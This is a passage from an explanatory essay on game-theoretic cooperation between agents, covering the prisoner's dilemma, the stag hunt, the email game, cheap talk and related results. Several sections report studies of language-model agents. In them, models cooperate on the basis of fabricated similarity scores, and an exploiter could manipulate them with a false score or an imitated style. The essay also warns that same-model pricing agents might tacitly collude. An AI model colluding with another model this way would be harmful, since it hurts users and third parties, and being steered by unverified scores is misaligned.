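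Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, make a third assumption, that when an agent considers departing from a shared strategy, its partner departs in the same way with probability b and otherwise keeps to the strategy. The strategy is stable if no departure would benefit the agent. When b is 0, this is the ordinary definition of an equilibrium between agents with the same strategy. When b is 1, exact copies must choose whatever shared strategy is best for them all.

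In the standard prisoner's dilemma, this model makes steady cooperation stable when b is at least 2/3. Suppose an agent considers defecting 1% of the time. It gains 2 each time it defects on a cooperator, but its partner will then defect in b × 1% of cases, each of which reduces the agent's payoff by 3. Defecting therefore doesn't raise the agent's payoff if 3b is at least 2. The calculation is the same for an altruist who puts a weight of 2/3 on its partner's payoff, so a selfish agent that expects its partner to mirror it can behave exactly like one that cares about its partner.

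### Is similarity a reason to cooperate?

The earlier result that defecting is always better in a single prisoner's dilemma relied on the assumption that the partner is equally likely to cooperate whatever the agent does. In these calculations, which use Fischer's rule, the partner instead cooperates with probability s if the agent cooperates and 1 − s if the agent defects.

Causal decision theorists reject this change. They hold that an agent should consider only what its choice causes, and choosing to cooperate does not cause the partner to cooperate. The agent may be able to infer from similarity what its partner will probably do, but defecting is better whatever the partner does.

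Evidential decision theorists reply that an agent should judge each option by the payoff it can expect if it chooses that option. An agent paired with an exact copy that always makes the same choice will get 3 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects, so they conclude that it should cooperate. A causal theorist can accept that pairs of evidential reasoners earn more, but will say that each was lucky to have a cooperative partner and would have earned even more by defecting.

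Philosophers have the same dispute about *Newcomb's problem*, in which a reliable predictor has put a large sum in a closed box only if it expected you to leave a small sum on the table. Causal theorists take both the box and the small sum because the contents of the box are already fixed. Evidential theorists leave the small sum because people who do so usually find the large one. Neither side has persuaded the other. The dispute may now matter in practice for cooperation, because AI agents may use the same model to make their decisions, as Kundu and colleagues point out. It once seemed to matter little because people rarely meet exact copies of themselves.

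Even an evidential reasoner needs a value of s that holds for both cooperation and defection, and a high rate of past agreement does not guarantee that. Suppose two agents have made the same choice in 95% of their past games because both nearly always defected. Their record provides very little evidence about what one will do if the other cooperates this time.

### Programs that see how similar they are

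The dispute disappears if the decision is which program to use. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) imagine two people who each submit a program to play a single prisoner's dilemma for them. Before choosing, each program receives one number that measures how different the two programs are, which is far less information than the other program's code would provide. The choice of program affects the number that the other program receives, so even a causal decision theorist has a reason to submit one that cooperates with similar programs.

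In the simplest example, T is 4 instead of 5, and the other payoffs are standard. Each person chooses a threshold, and their program cooperates if the difference it receives is no greater than that threshold. This difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each program. If both people choose a threshold of 1, the gap is 0 and both programs always cooperate.

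Suppose one person tries to exploit the other's program by lowering their own threshold to 0.9, so that the gap between the two thresholds is 0.1. Their program now cooperates only if the error is 0.8 or less, so it defects 20% of the time. The other program still has a threshold of 1, so it defects when the error is above 0.9, or 10% of the time. The first person earns 2.9 on average instead of 3, because lowering the threshold also made the two programs less similar.

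A higher temptation payoff (T) would reverse this result. With the standard T of 5, the same change would raise the person's average payoff to 3.08. Full cooperation would then be stable only if the measure of difference responded more sharply to small changes.

Oesterheld and colleagues also prove a folk theorem for programs of this kind. With some measures of difference, outcomes can be very unequal, as in repeated games. The range of possible outcomes is much narrower with measures that behave as one would expect, for example by treating copies as maximally similar. With these measures, the best equilibrium in a class of symmetric games that includes the example above gives both people the same payoff. If one person earned less, they could do better by submitting a copy of the other's program. Similarity can therefore help agents reach outcomes that are fair as well as cooperative, although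 the proof does not cover lopsided games such as the choice between two technical standards.

Programs that learn by trial and error do not easily find these equilibria. Oesterheld and colleagues trained pairs of neural networks on a more complex prisoner's dilemma, in which mutual cooperation was worth −1 and mutual defection −5. In 26 runs of ordinary training, where each network learned to do its best against the other, the networks usually ended up defecting and averaged −5.26. In another 28 runs, each network first learned to do well against copies of itself and against randomly generated networks. Of these 28 pairs, 26 settled into partial cooperation, and the average across all 28 was −2.77.

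A network prepared this way to tell its copies from random networks may still cooperate with a skilled opponent that resembles it but defects. The networks also cooperated almost fully after the first stage, but cooperated less after they trained against each other.

### Language models that learn they are similar

Kundu and colleagues tested whether language models cooperate when they learn that their partner is similar to them. They gave nine models a similarity score between 0% and 100% before a single prisoner's dilemma, and recorded ten decisions at each level. Without a score, eight of the nine defected almost every time, while the oldest model, GPT-4o, seemed to choose largely at random.

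Six models always defected at a score of 0%, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Its reasoning often resembled causal decision theory, treating the partner as a separate decision-maker that it could not influence. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but never when the score approached 100%.

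In their written reasoning, the models usually described cooperation as the best choice for themselves and rarely mentioned joint welfare, which suggests that concern for the partner was not the main cause. The results therefore differ from Perrault and Wilder's evidence that some models care about close copies. In their reasoning, many of the models also treated the score as the probability that the partner would make the same choice, much as Fischer's rule does. They mostly assumed that a partner that did not match them would defect.

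The models were much less careful about where the score came from. In one test, Kundu and colleagues told them it was based on particular questions, such as moral dilemmas, a personality test or difficult science problems, but this made little difference to how often they cooperated. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated even when the score was supposedly based on dice rolls or coin tosses. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 recognised that such scores meant nothing, but still cooperated some of the time when the score was 100%. In the first experiment, three models had also cooperated after learning only that a score existed but was unavailable.

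Kundu and colleagues then replaced the invented scores with real ones. When they measured similarity by how often two models gave the same answers to a set of very difficult questions, agreement was low and the models almost always defected. When the models instead judged similarity by reading their partner's answers and explanations to the same questions, they rated the partner as highly similar and cooperated much more. Two models may explain themselves in similar styles but make different decisions, so a model could cooperate with a partner because it sounds similar, even when the partner's behavior doesn't justify it.

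Someone could exploit this by giving an agent a false similarity score, and Kundu and colleagues warn against relying on scores that nobody can verify. Accurate scores carry a risk too, because agents that cooperate on the basis of similarity may harm their users or third parties. For example, two pricing agents built on the same model might keep prices high without exchanging any messages.

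## What an agent must know about another's objectives

An agent that has no reliable measure of similarity must predict its partner in some other way, most obviously by finding out what the partner wants. How much it has to find out depends on the game. In a long relationship, a record of the partner's conduct can be enough. If the partner moves second, the agent needs to know which of two outcomes he prefers. If both move at once, it may need to know all his payoffs. Even then, it may still be unable to predict his choice, which also depends on what he thinks the agent knows.

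### A record of conduct

An agent that plays tit-for-tat needs a record of its partner's moves and a way to tell cooperation from defection. It often doesn't need to know the partner's payoffs, because it can classify those moves using its own payoffs. In both the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, the partner cooperates by making the choice that leaves the agent better off, whatever the agent has chosen. The agent can therefore recognize defection without knowing the partner's motive.

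It is harder to know how to cooperate oneself. The seller has to know whether the shopkeeper would rather have unsold umbrellas back or let him sell them at half price. If he guesses wrong, she may mistake his error for cheating and retaliate. So reciprocity between agents that know nothing about each other's objectives works best when everyone can see what helps, as with paying a debt.

An agent doesn't need to know its partner's motives if it would lose only one round's payoff to a permanent defector. Motives matter when a single betrayal would do more damage than all the later rounds could repair. The agent may be unable to predict what its partner would do in that situation, even from a long record of good conduct.

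### Learning without others' payoffs

Agents might also start with no fixed strategy and adjust their behaviour as they go. Economists have long hoped to show that sensible adjustment leads to a Nash equilibrium. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, proved that no *uncoupled* rule, meaning one that does not use the other agents' payoffs, can guarantee this in all games. Such a rule may use the agent's own payoffs and everything the others are currently doing. Most familiar learning rules are uncoupled, since an agent needs only its own payoffs to find a good reply to what the others are doing.

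One proof uses a game for three agents, who each choose heads or tails. The first wants to differ from the second, the second from the third, and the third from the first. Each gets 1 for succeeding and 0 otherwise. In the only equilibrium, each chooses heads half the time.

Suppose the third agent gets 1.1 instead of 1 for choosing heads when the first chooses tails. In the new equilibrium, the first agent chooses heads about 52% of the time, while the other two stay at 50%. A rule that finds this equilibrium must leave the first agent at 52% when the others are at 50%. But the first agent's payoffs haven't changed and it can't see the third's, so the rule must also leave it at 52% in the original game, where it should return to 50%. The same argument applies to the other two agents, so none of them corrects its own errors, and Hart and Mas-Colell show that some small errors then grow.

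Rough knowledge of the others' payoffs doesn't solve the problem, because the proof needs only games that differ very slightly from the original. Earlier impossibility results assumed that agents move toward higher payoffs, but this one holds whether or not they are rational, because it depends only on what they know. It does assume that they adjust smoothly, without chance, and respond only to the current state of play. Hart and Mas-Colell later studied rules that involve chance in *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium* (2006).

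Uncoupled rules can still achieve a good deal:

- Some always lead to *correlated equilibria*, in which agents follow a shared signal that none of them gains by ignoring. Two firms that toss a coin to choose a technical standard are in such an equilibrium.
- Some reach a Nash equilibrium in special families of games, including two-player zero-sum games and games that agents can solve by repeatedly ruling out inferior choices.
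- Some stay close to a Nash equilibrium most of the time, although they keep leaving it.

The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt both belong to families of games in which uncoupled rules can reach an equilibrium, so the main obstacle to cooperation in them is not the theorem but that the equilibrium reached may not be cooperative. In a prisoner's dilemma, agents who look only at the current round end up in mutual defection. In the stag hunt, suppose two hunters gradually shift toward whichever choice currently has the higher expected payoff. They end up always hunting the stag if both start by hunting it more than 7/8 of the time, and always hunting hares if both start below 7/8.

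### One preference

The next most useful thing to know about a partner is whether he prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting a cooperator (whether his R exceeds his T). An agent with this preference is called an assurance type. In the trust game, the trustor needs to know nothing else about the trustee's objectives. If he prefers sharing to keeping everything, he will share, however weak the preference is and whether it comes from guilt, affection or a wish for more business.

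The same comparison is enough in a stag hunt if one hunter can visibly commit first. A partner who sees him waiting for the stag will join him, because joining gives the partner 9 and leaving gives 8. Even a selfish agent in a single prisoner's dilemma can use this information if it moves first. An assurance type copies the agent's move, so the agent gets 3 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects. The agent should cooperate if it thinks the chance that its partner is an assurance type is greater than one in three.

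This knowledge is less useful when the stakes change. A seller who would rather share than gain 2 by cheating might still cheat to gain 25. It is also less useful when both agents choose at once, because an assurance type cooperates only if he expects the other to cooperate. Suppose a hunter learns that his partner is an assurance type who thinks there is a 50% chance of company. With the usual payoffs, the partner needs to be at least 87.5% sure of company to hunt the stag, so he will hunt hares. If he is such a poor shot that his payoffs from hares are 2 and 1 instead of 8 and 7, he needs to be only 12.5% sure, so he will hunt the stag. The hunter has to know the other payoffs as well to tell these two partners apart.

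### The full payoffs

Even complete knowledge of a partner's payoffs is useful only for predicting what the partner will do. Aumann and Brandenburger (1995) begin *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* by observing that if each agent is rational and knows its own payoffs and what the others will choose, their choices form a Nash equilibrium, even if no agent knows another's payoffs. Hart and Mas-Colell point out that uncoupled rules use exactly this information. This information is enough to keep agents in an equilibrium but not to get them to one.

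Agents are usually unsure what others will choose, so Aumann and Brandenburger also ask when agents' expectations about one another will form an equilibrium. The answer depends on whether certain facts are common knowledge or only *mutual knowledge*, meaning that everyone knows them but may not know that the others do. Knowing a fact here means assigning it a probability of 1.

| What the agents must know or share | Two agents | Three or more agents |
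|---|---|---|
| Everyone's payoffs | Mutual knowledge | Mutual knowledge |
| That everyone is rational | Mutual knowledge | Mutual knowledge |
| What each expects the others to do | Mutual knowledge | Common knowledge |
| A common prior | Not needed | Needed |

The proof for two agents is short. If Colin knows Rowena's payoffs, that she is rational, and what she expects of him, then any choice he thinks she might make must be a best reply to her expectations. If Rowena knows the same things about Colin, then any choice she thinks he might make must be a best reply to his. Each one's expectations therefore contain only best replies to the other's, as an equilibrium requires.

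Three agents can all be rational, and have common knowledge of one another's payoffs and beliefs, without being in equilibrium. Suppose Rowena and Colin each choose heads or tails. She gets 1 if they match, and he gets 1 if they don't. Each thinks the other is equally likely to choose either. Matt can take 2 for certain, or bet that they will match, which pays 3 if he is right and nothing if he is wrong. If they choose independently, the bet is worth 1.5. But Matt thinks their choices tend to go together, with a 75% chance of a match, so he values the bet at 2.25 and takes it. The three are not in equilibrium, because the theory assumes that agents in an equilibrium choose independently. A common prior would rule out Matt's belief.

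An agent can sometimes know what another expects, though this may seem unrealistic. In Aumann and Brandenburger's example, a woman buying a car knows what statistics the salesman has on how customers bargain, and therefore what he expects of her. He may not realise that she knows, in which case his expectation is mutual knowledge but not common knowledge. They caution against making too much of the example, and their conditions for equilibrium are sufficient rather than necessary, since agents can also reach one by accident.

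The theorem has a more serious limitation for cooperation, which is that it doesn't single out one equilibrium. Two hunters meet every condition in the table if they know each other's payoffs, know that both are rational, and are each certain that the other will hunt hares. The same is true if each is instead certain that the other will hunt the stag. A hunter who knows what his partner wants can see that they would both be happier with the stag, and he may still be right to hunt hares.

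### When confirmation makes things worse

*The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) shows that a few messages between the hunters may not be enough for them to coordinate, even if both already know that the stag is there and what it is worth. In Rubinstein's paradox, two players must coordinate, but only one of them learns which game they are playing. However many statements of the form "I know that you know that I know" are true, their situation remains very different from one in which the game is common knowledge.

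A version for the hunters shows how this happens. Half the time there is no stag, and anyone who waits for one gets 0. Only the first hunter can see whether there is a stag. If there is, his phone automatically sends the second hunter a message. The second hunter's phone confirms it, the first hunter's phone confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message fails to arrive. Each message has a 1% chance of failing. Afterwards, each hunter looks at his phone and decides where to go. With the usual payoffs, neither should wait for the stag unless he is at least 87.5% sure that the other will wait too.

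| What a hunter knows | What probably happened | What his partner does in that case |
|---|---|---|
| Second hunter has no message | There is no stag (99%) | Hunts hares |
| First hunter sees a stag but has no confirmation | His message failed (50.3%) | Hunts hares |
| Second hunter has one message but no reply to his confirmation | His confirmation failed (50.3%) | Hunts hares |
| First hunter has one confirmation but no reply to his next message | That message failed (50.3%) | Hunts hares |

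The first hunter hunts hares when there is no stag, so the second does too when he gets no message. Now suppose the first sees a stag but gets no confirmation. His message is slightly more likely to have been lost than the confirmation, because a confirmation is sent only if the message arrives. There is at least a 50.3% chance that his partner got nothing and is hunting hares. The chance that his partner will join him in hunting the stag is less than half, so he hunts hares himself. The same reasoning applies to every later message. The hunters usually exchange dozens of messages and always hunt hares, even though both know the stag is there.

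The hunters would do better if the first hunter's phone sent a single message and the second hunter's phone could not reply. The first would then be 99% sure that his partner had received the message, and the second would know for certain that the first had seen the stag. Each could then hunt the stag whenever he knew of it. With automatic confirmations, whoever sent the last message doesn't know whether it arrived.

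*Faulty Communication* finds that the problem persists with more realistic timing and with more players who meet in public but never all together. It doesn't persist when both players learn about the game in the same way. In *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003), a mediator informs both players, and they can coordinate on the risky but more rewarding choice if messages fail rarely enough. A gamekeeper, for example, could send each hunter a separate message. A hunter who receives his doesn't know whether the other hunter has received one, but he is confident enough to act if the other message has at most a one in eight chance of failing.

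The hunters therefore don't need strict common knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* describes *approximate common knowledge* as a more plausible standard where strict common knowledge seems impossible. In one version, everyone is at least, say, 90% sure of a fact, at least 90% sure that everyone else is that sure of it, and so on. The gamekeeper's messages can create approximate common knowledge, but automatic confirmations can't, however many are sent.

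### Slight errors about payoffs

The hunters can also fail when each has a slightly different impression of the payoffs. *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) studies *global games*, in which chance determines the payoffs and each agent observes them with a small error.

Suppose the stag is worth 9 to each hunter if both hunt it and 0 to one who hunts it alone. Hares are worth *x* whatever the other hunter does, and each hunter estimates *x* with a tiny error. A hunter whose estimate is above 9 will hunt hares. If a hunter's estimate is just below 9, his partner's is about as likely as not to be above 9, so the stag is worth at most about 4.5 to him and he should hunt hares too. The same reasoning then applies to a hunter with a slightly lower estimate, and so on down to 4.5.

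The same reasoning also works upward from low values of *x*. If *x* is negative, say because of a fine for poaching hares, everyone hunts the stag. A hunter who thinks *x* is just above 0 therefore has about a 50% chance that the other hunter will join him for the stag. That makes the stag worth at least about 4.5 to him, so he hunts it too. The two lines of reasoning meet at 4.5. When *x* is 6, both hunters hunt hares even though they know that sharing the stag would be better for them. If they had seen *x* exactly, either choice could have been an equilibrium.

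van Damme and Carlsson prove that in games with two agents and two choices, this process selects the *risk-dominant* equilibrium as the errors shrink toward zero. To find it, one multiplies together what each agent would lose by departing from an equilibrium alone, and picks the equilibrium with the larger product. In the standard stag hunt, a hunter who leaves a stag hunt loses 1 and one who leaves a hare hunt loses 7. The products are 1 × 1 = 1 for the stag and 7 × 7 = 49 for hares, so hares are risk-dominant. In symmetric games like this one, the rule comes to the same thing as asking whether the break-even belief is above one half.

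This gives a second reason to reduce what a lone cooperator could lose. If a hunter who waits alone gets 6.5 instead of 0, the product for hares falls to 0.25. The stag then becomes risk-dominant, so slight doubt about the payoffs favours cooperation.

*Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games* (1993), also by van Damme and Carlsson, defends risk dominance with the example of a bet. You win $10,000 if a stranger accepts a similar bet and lose $90,000 if he declines. They think many people would hesitate to take it even if they could talk to the stranger first. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who introduced risk dominance, gave priority instead to an equilibrium that is better for everyone, though they knew this was hard to justify.

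By Harsanyi and Selten's criterion, cooperation is harder for larger groups. If two agents must both take part to earn a reward, cooperation is risk-dominant when the safe alternative is worth less than half of the reward. If ten must all take part, the safe alternative must be worth less than about 18% of the reward. Van Damme and Carlsson warn that theories of equilibrium selection that agree for two players generally disagree when there are more.

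The result also depends on the information the agents share. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare shows that agents choose the risk-dominant equilibrium if their individual errors vanish while their shared prior information stays vague. If the shared information also becomes precise at a suitable rate, either equilibrium can emerge, depending on what that information indicates. A public announcement that hares are scarce can therefore influence which equilibrium emerges in a way that two accurate private estimates can't, because each hunter knows the other has heard it.

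### When ignorance helps

In a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round, doubt about the other agent's objectives can sustain cooperation. Backward induction requires each agent to be certain that the other is selfish and will reason all the way back from the last round. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, removed a little of that certainty. Suppose Colin thinks there is a small chance that Rowena can only play tit-for-tat, when in fact she is rational and selfish.

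If Rowena ever departs from tit-for-tat, she reveals that she is selfish. Backward induction then applies, and both defect for the rest of the game. With the standard payoffs, she gets at most 5 in the round when she defects and 1 in each later round, which is at most 4 more than permanent mutual defection would give her.

Colin can cooperate until she defects and then defect for good. If she really is a tit-for-tat player, he gains 2 a round compared with mutual defection. If she isn't, he loses at most 1. With 100 rounds left and a 10% chance of tit-for-tat, he expects to gain at least 0.1 × 200 − 0.9 × 1, or 19.1, so whatever strategy he plays must give him at least that much. If Rowena plays tit-for-tat, her total is never more than 5 below his, because he can't exploit her twice without letting her catch up in between. So she also gains far more by imitating a tit-for-tat player than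 by defecting.

This holds until too few rounds remain. With the standard payoffs, the proof guarantees that Rowena will play tit-for-tat while more than 62 rounds remain if Colin puts the chance at 10%, or more than 602 if he puts it at 1%. These numbers don't depend on the length of the game, so in a game of 10,000 rounds, even a 1% doubt can support cooperation for more than nine tenths of the rounds. Kreps and colleagues note that their bounds are loose, so cooperation may last longer.

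During this time, a selfish Rowena acts exactly as a tit-for-tat player would, so Colin learns nothing from her good behaviour. After 5,000 friendly rounds, he should still think there is only a 1% chance that she is a tit-for-tat player. He has good reason to cooperate with her, but no more reason to trust her in the last round than he had in the first.

Cooperation can survive even when Colin knows that Rowena is selfish. Kreps and colleagues describe a case in which he knows this, but she isn't sure that he does. She plays tit-for-tat in the hope of deceiving him, and he pretends to be deceived because he profits from it. The same holds with further layers of doubt, such as when Rowena knows that Colin knows, but he isn't sure that she does. Cooperation survives as long as her selfishness isn't common knowledge.

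Doubt about the number of rounds can have a similar effect. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* shows that a very small departure from common knowledge of that number makes cooperation possible. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Andreoni and Miller tested the model by Kreps and colleagues in the laboratory and found that it appears to predict behaviour well.

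### Tit-for-tat players and assurance types

Cooperation depends on what kind of partner an agent thinks it might be facing. Kreps and colleagues also consider two agents who each see a small chance that the other is an assurance type, who prefers to cooperate if its partner does. Both can then cooperate until the last few rounds, with two qualifications.

Cooperation requires each agent to be unsure of the other's objectives. Suppose everyone knows that Rowena is selfish, while Colin may be an assurance type. Rowena will defect in the last round. Colin expects this, so he will defect too, even if he is an assurance type, because an assurance type doesn't want to cooperate alone. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, so cooperation unravels.

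Cooperation also isn't guaranteed, even if each agent is certain that the other is an assurance type. They then face a stag hunt in each round, and each will cooperate only if it expects the other to. The possibility of a tit-for-tat player has a stronger effect, because such a player opens with cooperation whatever it believes. In a long enough game, that possibility forces a selfish agent to cooperate most of the time, whereas the possibility of an assurance type only makes it reasonable to do so.

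### Why doubt has opposite effects

In both results, an agent might have a strategy that doesn't depend on anyone else's, and this remote possibility influences even agents who know that it isn't true. In the email game, the first hunter always hunts hares when there is no stag. His partner can't quite rule out this case, so he hunts hares too, and similar reasoning leads hunters who know much more to do the same. In the game Kreps and colleagues describe, Colin can't rule out that Rowena is a tit-for-tat player, so he cooperates, and a selfish Rowena finds it worthwhile to imitate one.

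The possible loss also differs. The hunters choose once, and a hunter who waits risks losing 7, if left alone, for the chance to gain 1. In a long prisoner's dilemma, an agent risks a single loss of 1 for a gain in every later round. Cooperating first then breaks even when far fewer than half of potential partners are conditional cooperators, so it is risk-dominant over permanent defection. Slight doubt therefore tends to favour defection in a single stag hunt with a large loss and cooperation in a long relationship, because those choices are less dangerous if the agent has misjudged its partner.

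Agents therefore don't always gain by disclosing more about themselves. Two hunters would benefit from a public announcement of their payoffs and plans, but Rowena and Colin would lose most of their gains if someone publicly proved that both are selfish and that the game will end in round 100.

### What learning programs have assumed

Programs that learn to cooperate have often had far more information about their partners than people do. In the experiments by Stastny and colleagues on rival fairness rules, for example, the programs had access to each other's exact rewards. The tit-for-tat programs needed this information both in training and in play, while those trained with the exact version of LOLA, a method that takes account of each other's learning, needed it only in training.

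Ordinary tit-for-tat doesn't use the partner's payoffs, because in the standard prisoner's dilemma someone has already labelled one choice "cooperate". The programs moved around a grid collecting coins, and nobody had labelled their moves, so the tit-for-tat programs had to work out which behaviour would be best for both players under a given rule. To do that, they needed to know what the other player gained or lost. A program could notice that it lost points when the other took one of its coins, but to know that it should leave the other's coins alone, it had to know that the other lost points too.

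Such access is reasonable in a simulation or among the parts of a single system, but much less so for two companies that train their agents separately, which is the situation Stastny and colleagues consider. A company that wants a good price has a strong incentive not to show the other side its agent's reward function. Agents without this access could use uncoupled rules, but in a single-round prisoner's dilemma those rules lead to defection if they reach a stable outcome. Agents that don't use such rules have to infer what their partners want.

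### How language models handle a partner's goals

LLM agents usually have no explicit objective that a partner could inspect. *Agentifying Agentic AI* (Dignum and Dignum, 2025) contrasts them with an older design in which an agent keeps separate records of its beliefs, desires and intentions. Agents of this older kind can reason about one another's goals. If two of them are booking flights for colleagues going to the same conference, one can tell the other the flight and seat number so that the colleagues can sit together.

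A partner has to infer an LLM agent's goals from its behaviour, which may not be consistent. For example, an agent books a flight home that leaves after the last session of a conference. The next time, it books one for the morning of the last day because the ticket is on sale. A partner who had inferred from the first trip that the agent cared most about attendance would have been wrong.

Dignum and Dignum also describe how an agent might misread a request. Suppose you want to avoid a visitor, so your agent asks the host's agent when the visitor will arrive. You want an answer only if the host's agent already knows, but it asks the visitor and mentions that you wanted to know. Older systems had different types of message for asking what an agent already knows and asking it to find out, whereas an agent that communicates in ordinary language has to guess the purpose behind the words.

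A table in one position paper describes LLM agents' ability to reason about others' beliefs and goals as "very rudimentary". This is a judgement, not a measurement. The same table seems too harsh in listing negotiation as absent, since language models have bargained with people and with one another in experiments, although they were rather too agreeable.

Experiments from 2026 show more about how language models use information they are given about a partner than about what they can infer on their own. Perrault and Wilder's results for GPT-5.6 Sol suggest that a description of a partner's goals can change how generous a model is. But some of the models that Kundu and colleagues tested relied on similarity scores from dice rolls, so a model may use such information whether or not it is reliable.

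Claude Fable 5.1 was generous in giving away its favourite tasks, but this could harm a partner with different tastes. A more careful agent would have wanted to know which tasks the partner preferred before giving any away.

In Chen's survival game, models had to infer from a teammate's behaviour how reliable it was, but the teammate had no hidden aim to discover. A harder test would give the teammate a hidden objective, such as exploiting cooperators once the stakes are high enough, and measure whether a model detects it from early moves and adapts in time.

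## How motives are revealed, and what can stand in for knowing them

Asking a partner about his objective reveals little, because an exploiter has as much reason as an honest partner to claim that he can be trusted. He can't exploit anyone who refuses to deal with him. What a partner says or does is informative about his motives only if he would have said or done something else had his motives been different. The shopkeeper can therefore look for something that an honest seller would do and a dishonest one would not, or she can arrange their dealings so that his motives matter less.

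### Promises that cost nothing

Economists call a message *cheap talk* if it is free to send, binds nobody and cannot be checked. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, argue that such messages can be useful but don't always lead agents to the best outcome. In one of their examples, Sally knows whether her ability is high or low, but her employer doesn't. She will tell the truth if able people enjoy the demanding job and everyone else finds it too stressful. But if the job pays so well that everyone wants it, she will claim high ability either way, and her employer will learn nothing from the claim.

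Farrell and Rabin apply two tests to an agent's announcement of what it will do. The announcement is *self-signalling* if the speaker wants others to believe it only when it is true. It is *self-committing* if the speaker does best to carry it out once others believe it.

| Message | Self-signalling | Self-committing |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm going to the first café" (friends who want to meet) | Yes | Yes |
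| "I will hunt the stag" (stag hunt) | No | Yes |
| "I will cooperate" (single prisoner's dilemma) | No | No |

The stag hunt is the disputed case. Robert Aumann, who proved the agreement theorem, argued in 1990 that a promise to hunt the stag conveys no information, because a hunter would make it whether or not he intended to keep it. A hunter who intends to keep his promise wants his partner to believe it, since he gets 9 if they both hunt the stag. A hunter who intends to hunt hares also wants to be believed, since he gets 8 if his partner hunts the stag and only 7 if his partner hunts hares too.

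Farrell and Rabin take this argument seriously but suspect that talking would still help the hunters a good deal. Farrell had suggested in 1988 that whether the argument holds depends on when the speaker decides what to hunt. If he has already chosen hares, he has good reason to mislead his partner. If he speaks first and decides afterwards, he may reason that his partner probably believed him, in which case the stag is his best choice too.

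Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, tested both ideas with 252 students in Barcelona. They played ten rounds, with a random partner each time. In most groups, one member of each pair sent a written message saying what they intended to do. Some senders wrote the message before choosing and others afterwards.

| Game | Senders who announced cooperation | Of these, senders who cooperated | Pairs in which both cooperated |
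|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt, no message | – | – | 16% |
| Stag hunt, message before choice | 95% | 94% | 86% |
| Stag hunt, choice before message | 82% | 57% | 38% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, message before choice | 79% | 10% | 2% |

In one of Charness's three stag hunts, which multiplied the standard payoffs by ten, a message raised the share of pairs who hunted the stag from 17% to 86%. Honesty alone cannot explain this, since nearly everyone who promised to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma broke their word, although only 18 people played that game. The results for senders who chose first are less certain. Two of the six groups almost always cooperated and two almost never did, so on the strictest test the six groups did not differ significantly from groups without messages.

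Aumann's argument also has some support. Charness reports an experiment by Clark, Kay and Sefton in which both players announced their intentions at the same time. After both had promised to cooperate, players did so only 50% of the time. They cooperated 96% of the time in a similar game where the safe choice paid the same whatever the partner did, so nobody gained by misleading the other player. People seem to notice when a speaker has a reason to lie. But when Charness used the payoffs from the first game and let only one player speak, both players cooperated in 84% of pairs, so the payoffs alone can't explain the 50% rate.

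The language models that Kundu and colleagues tested cooperated more with partners that merely sounded similar to them. Language models may therefore be too easily influenced by what a partner writes, and an exploiter might only need to imitate their style to gain their cooperation.

### Reports that are vague but honest

The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that two agents whose interests partly conflict can still communicate honestly if they are vague. Suppose the seller knows next month's demand, *t*, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The shopkeeper decides how much stock, *a*, to give him. She wants *a* to equal *t*, but he wants slightly more, because he loses nothing on unsold goods. His bias, *b*, is the extra amount he wants:

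shopkeeper's loss: (a − t)²

seller's loss: (a − t − b)²

Precise reports can't be honest, because he would report t + b if she believed his exact figures, and if she subtracted b from every figure, he would add it again.

Now suppose b is 0.1 and he says only "weak", when demand is below 0.3, or "strong", when it is above. She responds with the average for each case, 0.15 or 0.65. When demand is 0.2, he would like 0.3. Telling the truth gets him 0.15, which is closer to 0.3 than the 0.65 he would get by lying, so he tells the truth even though he would like to exaggerate a little.

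The dividing point *x* is the level of demand at which he doesn't mind which word he uses. There, the amount he wants lies halfway between her two responses:

x + b = ½[x/2 + (1 + x)/2]

Solving this gives x = 1/2 − 2b. As his bias grows, he says "weak" less often. When b reaches 1/4, he always says "strong", so she learns nothing from his reports. They can use three informative messages only if b is below 1/12, so when b is 0.1 they can use at most two. Those two messages still reduce her expected loss by 63% compared with hearing nothing.

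Communication can fail even when b is small. If she ignores everything he says, he has no reason to choose his words carefully, and if his words are random, she is right to ignore them. Farrell and Rabin call this *babbling* and find it absurd when people share a language and have no reason to lie.

A greater limitation for a trustor is that she must know b. Crawford and Sobel's model explains how to interpret a partner whose motives are known, but not how to discover those motives. Suppose she thinks b is 0.1 when it is really 0.3. The seller will then say "strong" whenever demand is above 0.1, and she will give him 0.65 in nine months out of ten.

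### Gestures that an exploiter would avoid

An agent can reveal its motives by doing something that would not be worthwhile for an agent with different motives. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, applied this idea to states that mistrust each other. His central result is that trustworthy agents can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. For example, a state might cut its military spending, which would harm an aggressor's plans more than those of a state that only wants to be secure.

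Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, describe a two-round version. Each agent is either an assurance type or selfish, and knows only its own type. An assurance type gets 2 from mutual cooperation and 1 from exploiting a cooperator, while a selfish agent gets 1 and 2 respectively. Both types get 0 from mutual defection and −1 from being exploited. The first round has the same payoffs multiplied by α, so an α of 0.3 makes it a small trial before the main transaction.

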